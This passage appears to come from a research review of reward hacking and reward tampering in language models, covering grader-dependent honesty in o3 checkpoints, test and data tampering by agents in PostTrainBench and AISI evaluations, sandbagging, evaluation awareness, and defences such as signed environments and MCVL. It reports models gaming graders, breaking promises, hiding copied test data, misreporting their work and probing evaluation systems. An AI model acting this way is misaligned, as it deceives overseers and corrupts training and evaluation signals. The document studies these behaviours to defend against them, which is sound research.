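Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that was part of o3's training. The run was meant to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. They finetuned 36 models from each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features and two directions, for a total of 144. They averaged the log-odds gap over 14 coding evaluations.

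The gap rose from the early checkpoints to the late one in all three comparisons that involved the grader, but changed little in the comparisons between users, leadership and the EU law. The rise was clearest on the short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises. It was smaller on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that involved a moral dilemma, where some comparisons showed no clear increase.

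A later checkpoint might simply be better at learning from the documents or recalling them. The flat comparisons do not rule this out, because if the model had always favoured the grader and had no preference among the other parties, better recall would widen only the gaps that involve the grader. Højmark and colleagues examined better learning, longer reasoning and several other explanations, and judged that none accounts for the rise.

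OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, describes a similar trend in what the model wrote. "Metagaming" is reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. It became more common over the same run, in tests of both alignment and capabilities. In one environment it increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also began using odd words for whatever might be judging it, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard". On alignment tests, the share of samples in which it wrote that it was taking such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although training had included no environments of that kind.

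A model can metagame without seeking reward, since it may think about a grader and then disregard it. Højmark and colleagues report evidence from Anthropic that such thoughts affect behaviour. Steering Claude Fable 5's internal activity away from its representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

All the evidence for a rise in the grader gap comes from one training run of one model. The tasks were mostly short. Something the researchers did not include, such as OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour, might influence the model even more. Finetuning on the documents could also have had side effects. Each rate comes from a single finetuned model, but when the researchers repeated one setting five times, the final rates stayed between 82% and 86%. The five sets of documents overlapped heavily, so the rates would probably have varied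 more with independent sets.

The method needed many rounds of adjustment before it worked reliably. A gap near zero on a new model could mean either that the model was not reward-seeking or that the documents had failed to change its beliefs. A more capable model might also notice that someone had altered its beliefs. Researchers also have not settled which training pressures cause the rise. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal method for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training.

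### Honesty that depends on the grader

Højmark and colleagues also tested a preference with more moral weight than the choice of quotation marks. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. In the test, the model needs administrator rights to use an editing tool, and to get them it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can finish the task only by breaking the promise.

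| Checkpoint | Breaks promise when the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards completion multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one.

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore changed little, and almost all of the effect came from learning that it rewards honesty. In that condition the leadership wanted the task finished, so the model was honest against its developers' stated wishes. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general.

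In one transcript, chosen by the researchers as an illustration, the late checkpoint wrote that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, and that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if it gave up. It then broke the promise while describing its own plan as deception. In a second test, where the model had to falsify a compliance report to avoid bad consequences, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

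The documents described situations much like the promise test, which may have made them unusually easy for the model to apply there. Even so, the results count against the bolder prediction in Turner's essay, since a policy gradient run produced a model whose honesty depended largely on what it thought the grader rewarded. The results do not contradict the modest version of the claim, because the early checkpoint had also been through reinforcement learning and its honesty depended much less on the grader.

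### Wider misbehaviour after exploiting graders

Learning to exploit graders can lead a model to misbehave elsewhere, though in principle it need not. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that after a model had learned to exploit the graders of its coding tasks, it also misbehaved more on prompts unlike those it had trained on.

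The model misbehaved less elsewhere when the training prompts presented the exploit as acceptable. Højmark and colleagues explain that this technique, known as inoculation prompting, narrows the difference between what the developers seem to want and what the grader rewards, but they regard it as a partial remedy. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that common interventions can hide the wider misbehaviour, which then appears only in particular contexts.

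Rewarding the same exploit had different effects depending on what the prompt implied about it, which fits Turner's account of how reward works. If an update strengthens the computations behind an action, a model that treats the exploit as cheating will learn something different from one that treats it as following instructions. On this view, the reward value alone does not determine what a model learns to pursue, and the model may learn to pursue something worse than reward.

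Models that reason about graders do not always misbehave more widely. OpenAI's researchers ran some of the same tests on o3 after its capabilities training and found no misaligned answers. Successful exploits were rare throughout that training, so it seldom reinforced cheating.

### Reward as an end or as a means

A model may pursue a grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as keeping training from changing some other goal. The grader gap cannot distinguish these motives, because both make the model's behaviour follow its beliefs about what the grader rewards as long as a grader is present.

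A model that values reward for itself and can override it has a direct reason to set it to a constant maximum. A model that seeks approval to protect another goal might also want a constant reward, but to stop learning. If someone else makes the reward constant and the model knows it, every response earns the same reward, so neither motive gives the model a reason to do its task one way rather than another.

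Some researchers think the odd-and-even results suggest that o3 wanted reward for its own sake, since a model with long-term plans would be unlikely to reveal itself for one number. Others reply that nobody had yet trained this model to appear well behaved, so it had little reason to hide anything. Its reasoning was also so convoluted that a reader could find support in it for nearly any motive.

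Later safety training doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI compared the late checkpoint with the released o3 on three tests:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| An impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Questions where a high score blocks the model's deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |

Misconduct on the log test also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya consider two explanations: the model had learned to act well for good reasons, or it had learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. On the questions about deployment, deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

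A model that protects its goals from training has to think about what training will reinforce. Apollo Research found such reasoning in GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, without trying to elicit it. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe transcripts from ordinary evaluations that mentioned neither training nor future models. They use the term "update-aware reasoning" for what the model occasionally did in these transcripts, which was to reason that a misaligned action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later, and to consider this when deciding how to act.

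In these transcripts, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with other goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and pursue those goals afterwards. Their best guess is that this reasoning grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. If so, training that teaches a model to seek a high score may later lead it to consider how the score will change its weights.

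## Language-model agents with access to scoring or training code

A model can change only the scoring code it can access. Coding agents can often access much of it, because they run commands and edit files, sometimes in the same folder as the tests that will score their work. Some are also assigned to train other models.

People use "reward hacking" for at least three things that such an agent might do:

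| What the agent changes | What it would gain | Whose weights would change | Evidence that models do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test that scores its current task | A pass it did not earn | Nobody's, if the model has finished training | Strong: several independent testers have seen it in released models |
| The data or evaluation of a model it is training | A higher score for the model it hands in | The other model's | Good but narrow: most of it comes from one benchmark |
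| The reward that updates its own weights | Higher reward, or influence over what it learns | Its own | Limited: models have learned to do it in experiments that made it easy |

The same act can belong in two rows, depending on whether the model is being trained. A released model that overwrites a test file gets a false pass, but its weights stay the same. When a model does this during reinforcement learning, as Redwood Research's copies of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 did, the false pass is also a training reward, so the next update can make overwriting more likely.

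### Changing the test for the current task

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) is an early account by METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR had seen models from several developers get impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in its scoring code or subverting the task setup. The same models disavowed such strategies when asked about them, so METR concluded that they understood what users wanted and did something else. That is a fair reading, though a model that condemns cheating in conversation may still not consider, during a task, whether its next step is cheating.

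Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, built a set of programming problems on which cheating is easy. An agent can hardcode the expected answers, which is reward gaming because the test stays intact, or edit the test file, which is reward tampering. To detect cheating, the researchers used held-out tests, a language-model judge and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. The check for edits can detect only tampering.

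Users of released models report tampering too. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, mostly from software forums. A language model classified 45 as test tampering, 24 as self-modification and 1,566 as "overeagerness". Nobody has verified the reports or counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often these problems occur. Users of a released product also have no access to the code that trained it, so even the self-modification cases are unlikely to involve a training reward.

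### Training another model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can carry out post-training, the stage that turns a model that only predicts text into a useful assistant. Each run paired one of four small base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with one of seven benchmarks. The agent had ten hours, one H100 graphics processor and internet access to raise the model's score as high as possible.

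The agent could choose its own data and training methods, but it was not allowed to train on the benchmark's test questions or answers, change the evaluation script, or start from any model other than the one provided. After each run, a language-model judge read the code. If the judge found test data in the training set or a substituted model, the run received the untrained model's score.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average of 23.2%. The untrained models averaged 7.5%, and the versions finished by the small models' developers averaged 51.1%. Opus 4.6 also broke the rules most often. In an audit of a later batch of agents, the judge found 23 cases of test data in the training set (contamination), 12 of them in Opus 4.6's 84 runs.

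Opus 4.6's 12 contamination cases, an average of one in seven runs, were concentrated on HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, which accounted for eight of them. Opus 4.6 had three HumanEval runs with each of the four base models. It never contaminated a run with one of those models, SmolLM3, so the eight cases came from the remaining nine HumanEval runs, and contamination was close to its normal behaviour on that benchmark. On the other six benchmarks, the judge flagged only four of its 72 runs.

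The violations ranged from blatant to arguable. Some agents loaded a benchmark's test set and trained on it directly, and MiniMax M2.5 wrote in a code comment that it was repeating the data to overfit. Others copied test questions into data they described as synthetic. In one such case, Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in the copied problems but changed nothing else, which looks like an attempt to hide the copying. Agents also studied which test questions the small model got wrong and wrote training data to target those failures. In a more arguable case, Opus 4.6 used a public dataset that contains problems derived from HumanEval, possibly without knowing it.

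After its own training attempts produced unusable results, Kimi K2.5 submitted a finished model it had downloaded and said so in its script's notes. Under an earlier, simpler version of the instructions, an agent running on OpenAI's Codex changed the evaluation code to raise its scores. Rank and colleagues then rewrote the instructions and added the judge.

#### Mistakes and lapses

The pattern on the function-calling benchmark BFCL is harder to classify. BFCL tests whether a model can write a correct request to a software tool, and its evaluation questions are labelled "train" on Hugging Face's site. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on them, with three of the four base models over 12 runs. Rank and colleagues call this a consistent pattern of reward hacking, but also write that the agent failed to recognise what the data were. If so, it broke the rule by mistake, which suggests carelessness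 more than a willingness to cheat.

The same agent once generated training data with an OpenAI account that the researchers had provided only for evaluation. About two and a half hours into the run, it noted that this was not allowed. After several hours of training attempts that produced garbled text, it used the account for this purpose anyway at around the seventh hour, without mentioning the ban. Rank and colleagues suspect that the instruction was no longer in the model's context window by then.

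#### Agents that kept to the rules

Most agents showed they knew the contamination rule, and they mostly looked for other datasets on similar subjects. When Claude Opus 4.5 trained a model for HumanEval, it wrote a filter to remove any example containing one of more than 70 function names from the test. In another run, Claude found that the finished version of a small model was already good at function calling, but after rereading the instructions, it went back to the base model it was supposed to train. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no contamination in any run, and GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive case.

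An earlier Gemini model worked around a restriction after training a small model on the wrong conversation format. It relabelled the small model so that the evaluation script would use that format. It described the workaround in its final message, so a user who reads the message can decide whether to accept the result.

Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, since the highest-scoring agent also had the most violations. Gemini 3.1 Pro is evidence against this, because it came second with 21.6% and had no violations. The judge can also miss real violations or flag false ones, and many agents were run only once per task.

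In all these cases, training changes the small model and not the agent's own weights. The small model may learn to recall test answers without getting better at the skill the test measures, which misleads anyone who relies on its score. Most of the corruption went through data because most agents used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model from example answers and needs no reward function. Only the Claude agents used reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied GRPO in a third of its tasks and wrote its own reward functions, which checked whether the answer was correct.

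### Letting a model set its own reward

The self-grading experiment by Africa and Ting bears more directly on an agent's own training. In addition to the experiment, they prove a simple condition under which controlling the measurement beats doing the task. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, a manipulating action is available in every state and always earns 1, and no honest action earns more than $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, where $r_{\text{task}}$ is below 1. An agent that always manipulates gets 1 now and 1 on every later step. An agent that acts honestly once gets at most $r_{\text{task}}$ for that step and can do no better than 1 on every later step. The later rewards therefore cancel at best, and manipulating is better by at least

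$$1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

If honest work earns at most 0.2, the agent forgoes at least 0.8 in reward with each honest step. The advantage of manipulation shrinks as the agent gets better at the task, and disappears if honest work always earns the maximum. The proof also assumes that manipulation carries no penalty, takes effect immediately and is always possible. A penalty for getting caught, or an edit that takes several steps, can reverse the result.

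In the experiment described earlier, two groups of models graded their own work and used the same prompts, but one group's grades set the reward and the other's had no effect on it. Any difference between the groups therefore comes from control over the reward, not from self-grading. Each model trained with REINFORCE for 500 rounds on 100 examples of one task: writing one-sentence news summaries, doing single-digit arithmetic, or judging whether a film review was positive.

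When models' own grades set their reward, they overrated their summaries by about 0.92 on average, but their judgements of film reviews by only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suspect that ambiguous tasks make a guaranteed top grade more attractive, but much of the difference may arise simply because grades cannot exceed 1. A model that is right 80% of the time can overrate itself by at most 0.20, while one that scores 0.05 on summaries can do so by up to 0.95. Ordinary overconfidence explains another part, since models still overrated their summaries when their grades had no effect. On reviews and arithmetic, they then showed almost no inflation or even underrated themselves. Control over the reward therefore accounted for only about 0.37 of the 0.92 inflation for summaries, but for roughly the whole 0.20 for reviews.

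In this experiment, the model changed the reward that updated its own weights, which few other studies let a model do. The researchers made the grade part of the model's answer, so it did not have to find any code, get past any protection or break any rule. Training reinforced high grades because they earned more reward. The result is good evidence that training will reinforce control over reward once a model has it, but much weaker evidence about whether a model would seek that control. Both models were also small.

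### Language models in the safety gridworlds

In 2017, before language models could act as agents, Jan Leike and colleagues published the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine puzzles for problems of this kind. Each is a small grid in which an agent moves one tile at a time. Five of them have both an observed reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the grids to text and gave them to four language models without describing the goal, the reward or any safety rule.

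Tomato Watering comes closest to reward tampering. The agent is supposed to water plants, but it can use a bucket that makes every plant look watered, much like the delusion box. GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41, so it got most of its reward from plants that only looked watered. Its reward was still far below the estimated maximum of 55, which suggests it did not exploit the bucket systematically. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had an observed reward and a hidden score of 5.01 each.

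Boat Race is a simplified version of CoastRunners that rewards the agent for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one arrow, even after writing in its reasoning that it was oscillating. It earned 9.43, less than the 24.07 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned by driving full laps.

Some of these failures could be misunderstandings, because the prompts left out the goal. To check, Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps. Its hidden score on Boat Race rose from −9 to 22, compared with 48 for the Thinking model, which got no hint. They conclude that unclear instructions are not the main problem, but the hint closed more than half of the gap between the two models. Misunderstanding can also look like good behaviour. In a puzzle about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score because it mistook the shutdown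 tile for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the grids. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the designers want the agent to avoid it at all times. The models had low observed rewards and hidden scores before training. Afterwards, the 14-billion-parameter model had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. In Boat Race, the two larger models settled on the back-and-forth trick and ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. The Thinking model had earned only slightly more reward with full laps, so the reward did little to favor laps over the trick during training.

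The models had learned a rewarding habit early and never sampled the intended route, so GRPO had no better attempts to compare it with. Scoring individual steps, telling the models to explore, showing them more of their history and adding an entropy bonus all failed to help. On a grid where the agent loses 1 point per step and must cross an island to reach a goal, most of the models learned to walk into the water. Walking into the water ends the episode and its penalties, just as falling down the stairs would for the parcel robot.

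None of the nine grids lets an agent edit its reward function. In Tomato Watering, an agent can falsify the function's inputs, but that grid was not one of the four used for training. The study therefore shows that training strengthened reward gaming, but not whether it would strengthen tampering in the same models.

### How often current models cheat

Testers now publish cheating rates for models that people use. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven models with the lowest rates all come from those two companies.

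In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute published its own tests in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The models tested had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system within set limits. Going outside those limits counted as cheating. Constantin (2026) gives the cheating rates, based on 475 runs per model, in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

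| Tester | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gray Swan | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gray Swan | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gray Swan | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| AISI | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |
| AISI | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| AISI | GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| AISI | GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |

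The two sets of figures are not comparable because the tasks and definitions of cheating differ. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the language model that monitored the runs may have missed some attempts. AISI found no clear relationship between how capable models are and how much they cheat, and attributes the differences between models largely to how developers trained them.

When AISI asked the models about what they had done, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not discuss the cheating. In some cases it included the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action anyway. In one exercise, which a configuration error had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off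 a security alert but did no damage.

#### How much the rates depend on the situation

Changing the instructions can greatly affect how often models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks with three different prompts. Cheating fell from 33.0% with the ordinary prompt to 8.5% with one that listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, but four models cheated more after a warning. Some of the remaining cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the test infrastructure, so a stricter prompt can reduce total cheating while making tampering a larger share of it.

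*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents were also more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, in experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted. The effect carried over to a new problem with no record of earlier work, where 70% of these exposed agents cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat.

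A model may also behave differently when it is told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment designed to elicit one. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These figures come from a single environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls them tentative.

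On a larger set of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. peralice at first thought some of the cases the grader flagged were false alarms, because Fable's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest, but the numbers in its code differed from those it had reported. Fable also exploited the grader of an ordinary programming task that wasn't designed as a trap. A low cheating rate on obvious traps may therefore overstate how honest a model is on other tasks.

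Anthropic's audit of the closely related Mythos 5.2 found internal activity in 43% of transcripts suggesting that awareness of a test had shaped a choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can correct a cheating rate for test awareness.

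### Why cheating rates do not measure tampering with one's own reward

When released models are tested, their weights are fixed, so an agent that overwrites a test gets a passing result but no training update. NIST, the US standards agency, accordingly distinguishes reward hacking during training from the use of loopholes in an evaluation, though it notes that a model may have learned such strategies in training. A high cheating rate may therefore reflect what past training reinforced. It cannot directly show whether the model would change its own training reward, because the model had no access to one during the test.

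Many of the acts that count as cheating also don't involve a scorer. AISI counts searching the web for a published solution. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using. A model could have a very high cheating rate on evaluations like these without ever altering a test or a reward function.

The motives may differ as well. An agent that overwrites a failing test may only be trying to finish a user's task. Editing its own training code wouldn't help with that task, so the agent would need a motive of its own, such as wanting reward or protecting a goal from further training. It would also have to recognise that the code was part of its own training. Past training may also have taught it to tamper with tests but not with training code, since GRPO can reinforce an edit that raises a single rollout's score but not one that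 gives every rollout the same score.

A low rate in testing does not rule out rare tampering, either. If a model changed its own reward in one of every 10,000 opportunities, a test with 475 runs would miss this about 95% of the time. A training run with a million rollouts would contain about 100 such edits, and the updates could then make them more common.

A more direct experiment would give an agent write access to a reward function, telling it in half of the runs that the function trains a different model and in the other half that it trains the agent itself. If the agent believed what it was told, the difference in how often it edited the function would isolate the effect of having its own training at stake.

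## Ways to keep reward tied to outcomes

Developers can protect a reward function without first finding out whether a model would try to change it. They can put the code out of the agent's reach and choose training methods that are less likely to reinforce an override. None of these measures covers every place where an override can enter.

### Computing the reward out of reach

The most direct protection is to compute the reward after the rollout ends, in a separate process that the agent can't write to. The parcel robot's own computer would only drive the robot, and a second computer would weigh the doormat at the end of the episode. The robot could no longer replace the delivery test with `reward = 1.0`, but it could still pass the test by leaving a brick on the mat instead of the parcel.

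*Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a strict version of this arrangement for agents that run commands. The agent works in a container, an isolated software environment, without internet access. A program outside the container runs and records each command, and another program that the agent can't reach cryptographically signs the record. After the episode, a verifier with no network connection computes the reward from the signed record, which includes the final state of the files and services. If someone has altered the record, the signature no longer matches and the reward is 0. Anyone with a copy of the record can recompute the reward later and check whether the stored score has changed. The signatures don't cover what the training program does with the score afterwards, so a wrapper or a weight of 0 in a configuration file would still take effect.

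Some files must still pass from the agent's environment to the verifier's. The method in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) runs a correct solution once, records which files it changes, and initially transfers only those. The benchmark in *sudo L7* (2026) copies the grading criteria into the container only after the agent's turn, so the agent can't read them. It also stops any programs the agent left running, which could otherwise change files during grading. It takes the grade from the grader's own output rather than a file the agent could have written in advance.

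*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined what six standard isolation measures would each prevent on their own. Running the verifier in a separate environment removed most of the exposure in four of the paper's seven categories. None of the six measures helped with scoring rules that don't capture the purpose of the task, or with graders that "fail open" by counting an error as a pass. The pytest grader described earlier, which passes every exit code except 1, has this second fault, and moving it to another machine would not fix it.

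The submitted work can also contain an override. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that had to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs. The verifier ran in isolation and rebuilt the project from scratch, but the agent's submission included a setting that turned off Lean's central check, so an invalid proof received the full reward.

### Held-out tests, file checks and caps

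Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, stop it from earning a pass by editing the visible tests or hardcoding their answers. Ghosh's verifier runs the submitted code under an account with almost no permissions so that the code cannot read the hidden answers. The verifier also accepts only the value that the code returns for each test, so printing a fake summary has no effect.

Most held-out tests check only the final result. In one of Ghosh's tasks, the agent has to replace a leaked password in a simulated cloud service without opening other services' secret files. Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 opened such a file in 11 of 24 episodes, each time while searching the whole code repository for the leaked password. This looks more like carelessness than cheating, but a test of the final result would miss it either way. When Ghosh restated the rule at that step of the instructions,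 the count fell to 0 of 24.

A verifier can detect an edited reward function or test by comparing each file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, with the original. This works only for the files it checks. An agent might instead add a new file that Python loads in place of pytest, for example, so Ghosh's verifier looks for such files too. The earlier `AlwaysOne` wrapper would also go undetected if the verifier checked only the parcel program. A matching hash shows only that the code is unchanged, so a grader that always had a misspelled variable name would pass this check every time.

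Testing the grader on cases with known answers can find such bugs. Before releasing a task, Ghosh requires that honest solutions score 1 and scripted cheats score 0. The three published tasks come with 4 honest solutions and 40 cheats. A grader that always gives the same reward fails this test, because honest solutions and cheats must score differently. Developers could replay the same cases during training to catch a grader that breaks later. The list contains only cheats that someone has thought of, so Ghosh adds a new one whenever another flaw in the grader is found.

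A cap on the reward limits how far one false score can distort an update, but an override that writes the maximum still gives the agent as much reward as a real success. The cap belongs in the training program, because a cap inside the reward function disappears when someone replaces the function. Suppose the parcel robot makes its reward a constant 1 per step, with no discounting. A cap of 1 per step still lets it collect 10 in a ten-step episode, while a cap of 1 on the whole episode reduces this to the reward for a real delivery. Developers should log scores before applying the cap, because capping can hide evidence of a fault, such as a score of 100 apparently returned by a program that can return only 0 or 1.

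### Recognising an override in the logs

The spread of rewards within each group falls to zero when a grader gets stuck or a model masters its task. This also happens when a model has learned to cheat on every attempt, as Jose and Stastny observed in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). To tell these cases apart, developers need to know how suddenly the reward changed and whether an independent measure, such as hidden tests on another machine, changed with it.

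| Cause | Average reward | Spread within groups | Independent measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model masters the task | Climbs towards the maximum | Shrinks gradually | Climbs too |
| The grader sticks at 1 | Jumps to 1 | Zero at once | Doesn't jump |
| The grader sticks at 0 | Drops to 0 | Zero at once | Doesn't drop |
| The model learns to fake passes | Climbs as the habit spreads | May grow before it shrinks | Stays flat or falls |
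| An override fakes a few passes | Rises slightly | Looks normal | Stays flat |

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of faked passes in *MONA*. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on their correctness, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to a high measured reward but a low score on hidden tests. The model had learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so code that always returned that answer would pass.

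Some training programs discard groups whose rewards are all the same, which hides the most obvious sign of a constant reward. *WebHarbor* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, does this and keeps 48 other groups for each round of training. Statistics from the groups it keeps will always show some spread, so developers should watch how many it discards. If half of all groups normally have a spread, the program has to sample about 96 to keep 48, but it has to sample about 480 if a fault makes nine in ten groups constant.

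An override is harder to detect when the rewards it produces look plausible. Suppose a model solves 30% of problems, and an override turns 15% of its failures into passes. The average reward rises from 0.30 to about 0.41, which looks like ordinary progress, and the spread of rewards within groups grows a little. But about 26% of the passes are false. If developers regraded ten randomly chosen passes on a separate system, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false pass. If the override turned only 1% of failures into passes, they would need to regrade about 130 passes for the same chance.

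The accuracy of detection also depends on the source of the evidence. Zheng and colleagues identified reward hacking with 96% accuracy using records kept by the surrounding infrastructure, while a detector that read only the agent's transcript reached 36%.

### Screening new experience

If a false reward gets past these protections, developers can still try to keep the agent from learning from it. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, do this by applying current-reward evaluation to one experience at a time. An experience here is a single step, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The method, MCVL, works with agents that learn action values from a replay buffer of such experiences:

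1. Before the main training, developers collect data that contain no reward hacking. They use these data to train a reward model $R_\psi$, which predicts the reward for an action, and an action-value network $Q_\theta$.
2. During training, the program compares each observed reward with the reward model's prediction. If the two nearly agree, it adds the experience to the buffer.
3. If they don't, the program makes two copies of the agent. It trains one on the existing buffer and the other on the buffer plus the new experience, with the same number of updates.
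4. It runs both copies from the same starting states and scores what they do. During scoring, it keeps $R_\psi$ and $Q_\theta$ frozen at their current values.
5. It admits the experience only if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the experience and resets the environment.

The score for a run of $n$ steps adds up the predicted rewards and then uses the action-value network to estimate the rest:

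$$\hat G_n = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t R_\psi(s_t, a_t) + \gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n, a_n)$$

Suppose the parcel robot has trained on normal deliveries and then happens to make an edit that gives it a reward of 1 on every step. The copy that trains on this experience learns to make the edit and keep its parcel. The frozen reward model still predicts 0 for steps without a delivery, so this copy scores lower than the one that keeps delivering, and the program discards the experience.

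Opryshko and colleagues prove a limit on the method's mistakes. If every score is within $\epsilon$ of the true return, the difference between two scores is off by at most $2\epsilon$. The program therefore rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\epsilon$. These limits depend on $\epsilon$, which is not guaranteed to be small.

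The researchers tested MCVL on four grid puzzles, including Absent Supervisor, Tomato Watering and a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid in which a switch changes the observed reward for rocks to +10. They also added false rewards to three simulated robot tasks, such as 50 points for a robot arm that held its tip in a small region for 15 steps. With ordinary training the agents exploited the false rewards, but with MCVL they performed about as well on all seven tasks as agents trained on the true reward.

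Much of MCVL's success came from the clean starting data. When Opryshko and colleagues removed the screening and trained agents on the frozen reward model's predictions, the agents still matched the true-reward agents on five of the seven tasks. The clearest benefit of screening was in Absent Supervisor, where performance collapsed without it. The Tomato Watering result is harder to interpret because the researchers gave MCVL a model of the environment that the bucket could not distort.

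Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robot tasks. The grid puzzles needed thousands of trial updates for most checks, which would take a very large amount of computation for a large language model. Without clean starting data, MCVL failed and behaved like the ordinary learner. It does not protect against an override already present when developers collect those data, or against an agent that can edit the screening program. It also accepts, without a check, any override that changes the reward by less than the threshold in step 2.

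### Approval instead of outcomes

An older line of work tried to remove the incentive to tamper while leaving the reward exposed. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world with no secure channel for rewards. The world stored each reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. Moving one block changed a single reading, while moving the other changed all later readings.

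Uesato and colleagues used this world to test decoupled approval, in which a supervisor rates an action sampled independently of the one the agent takes. The agent's task was to collect apples.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
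| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

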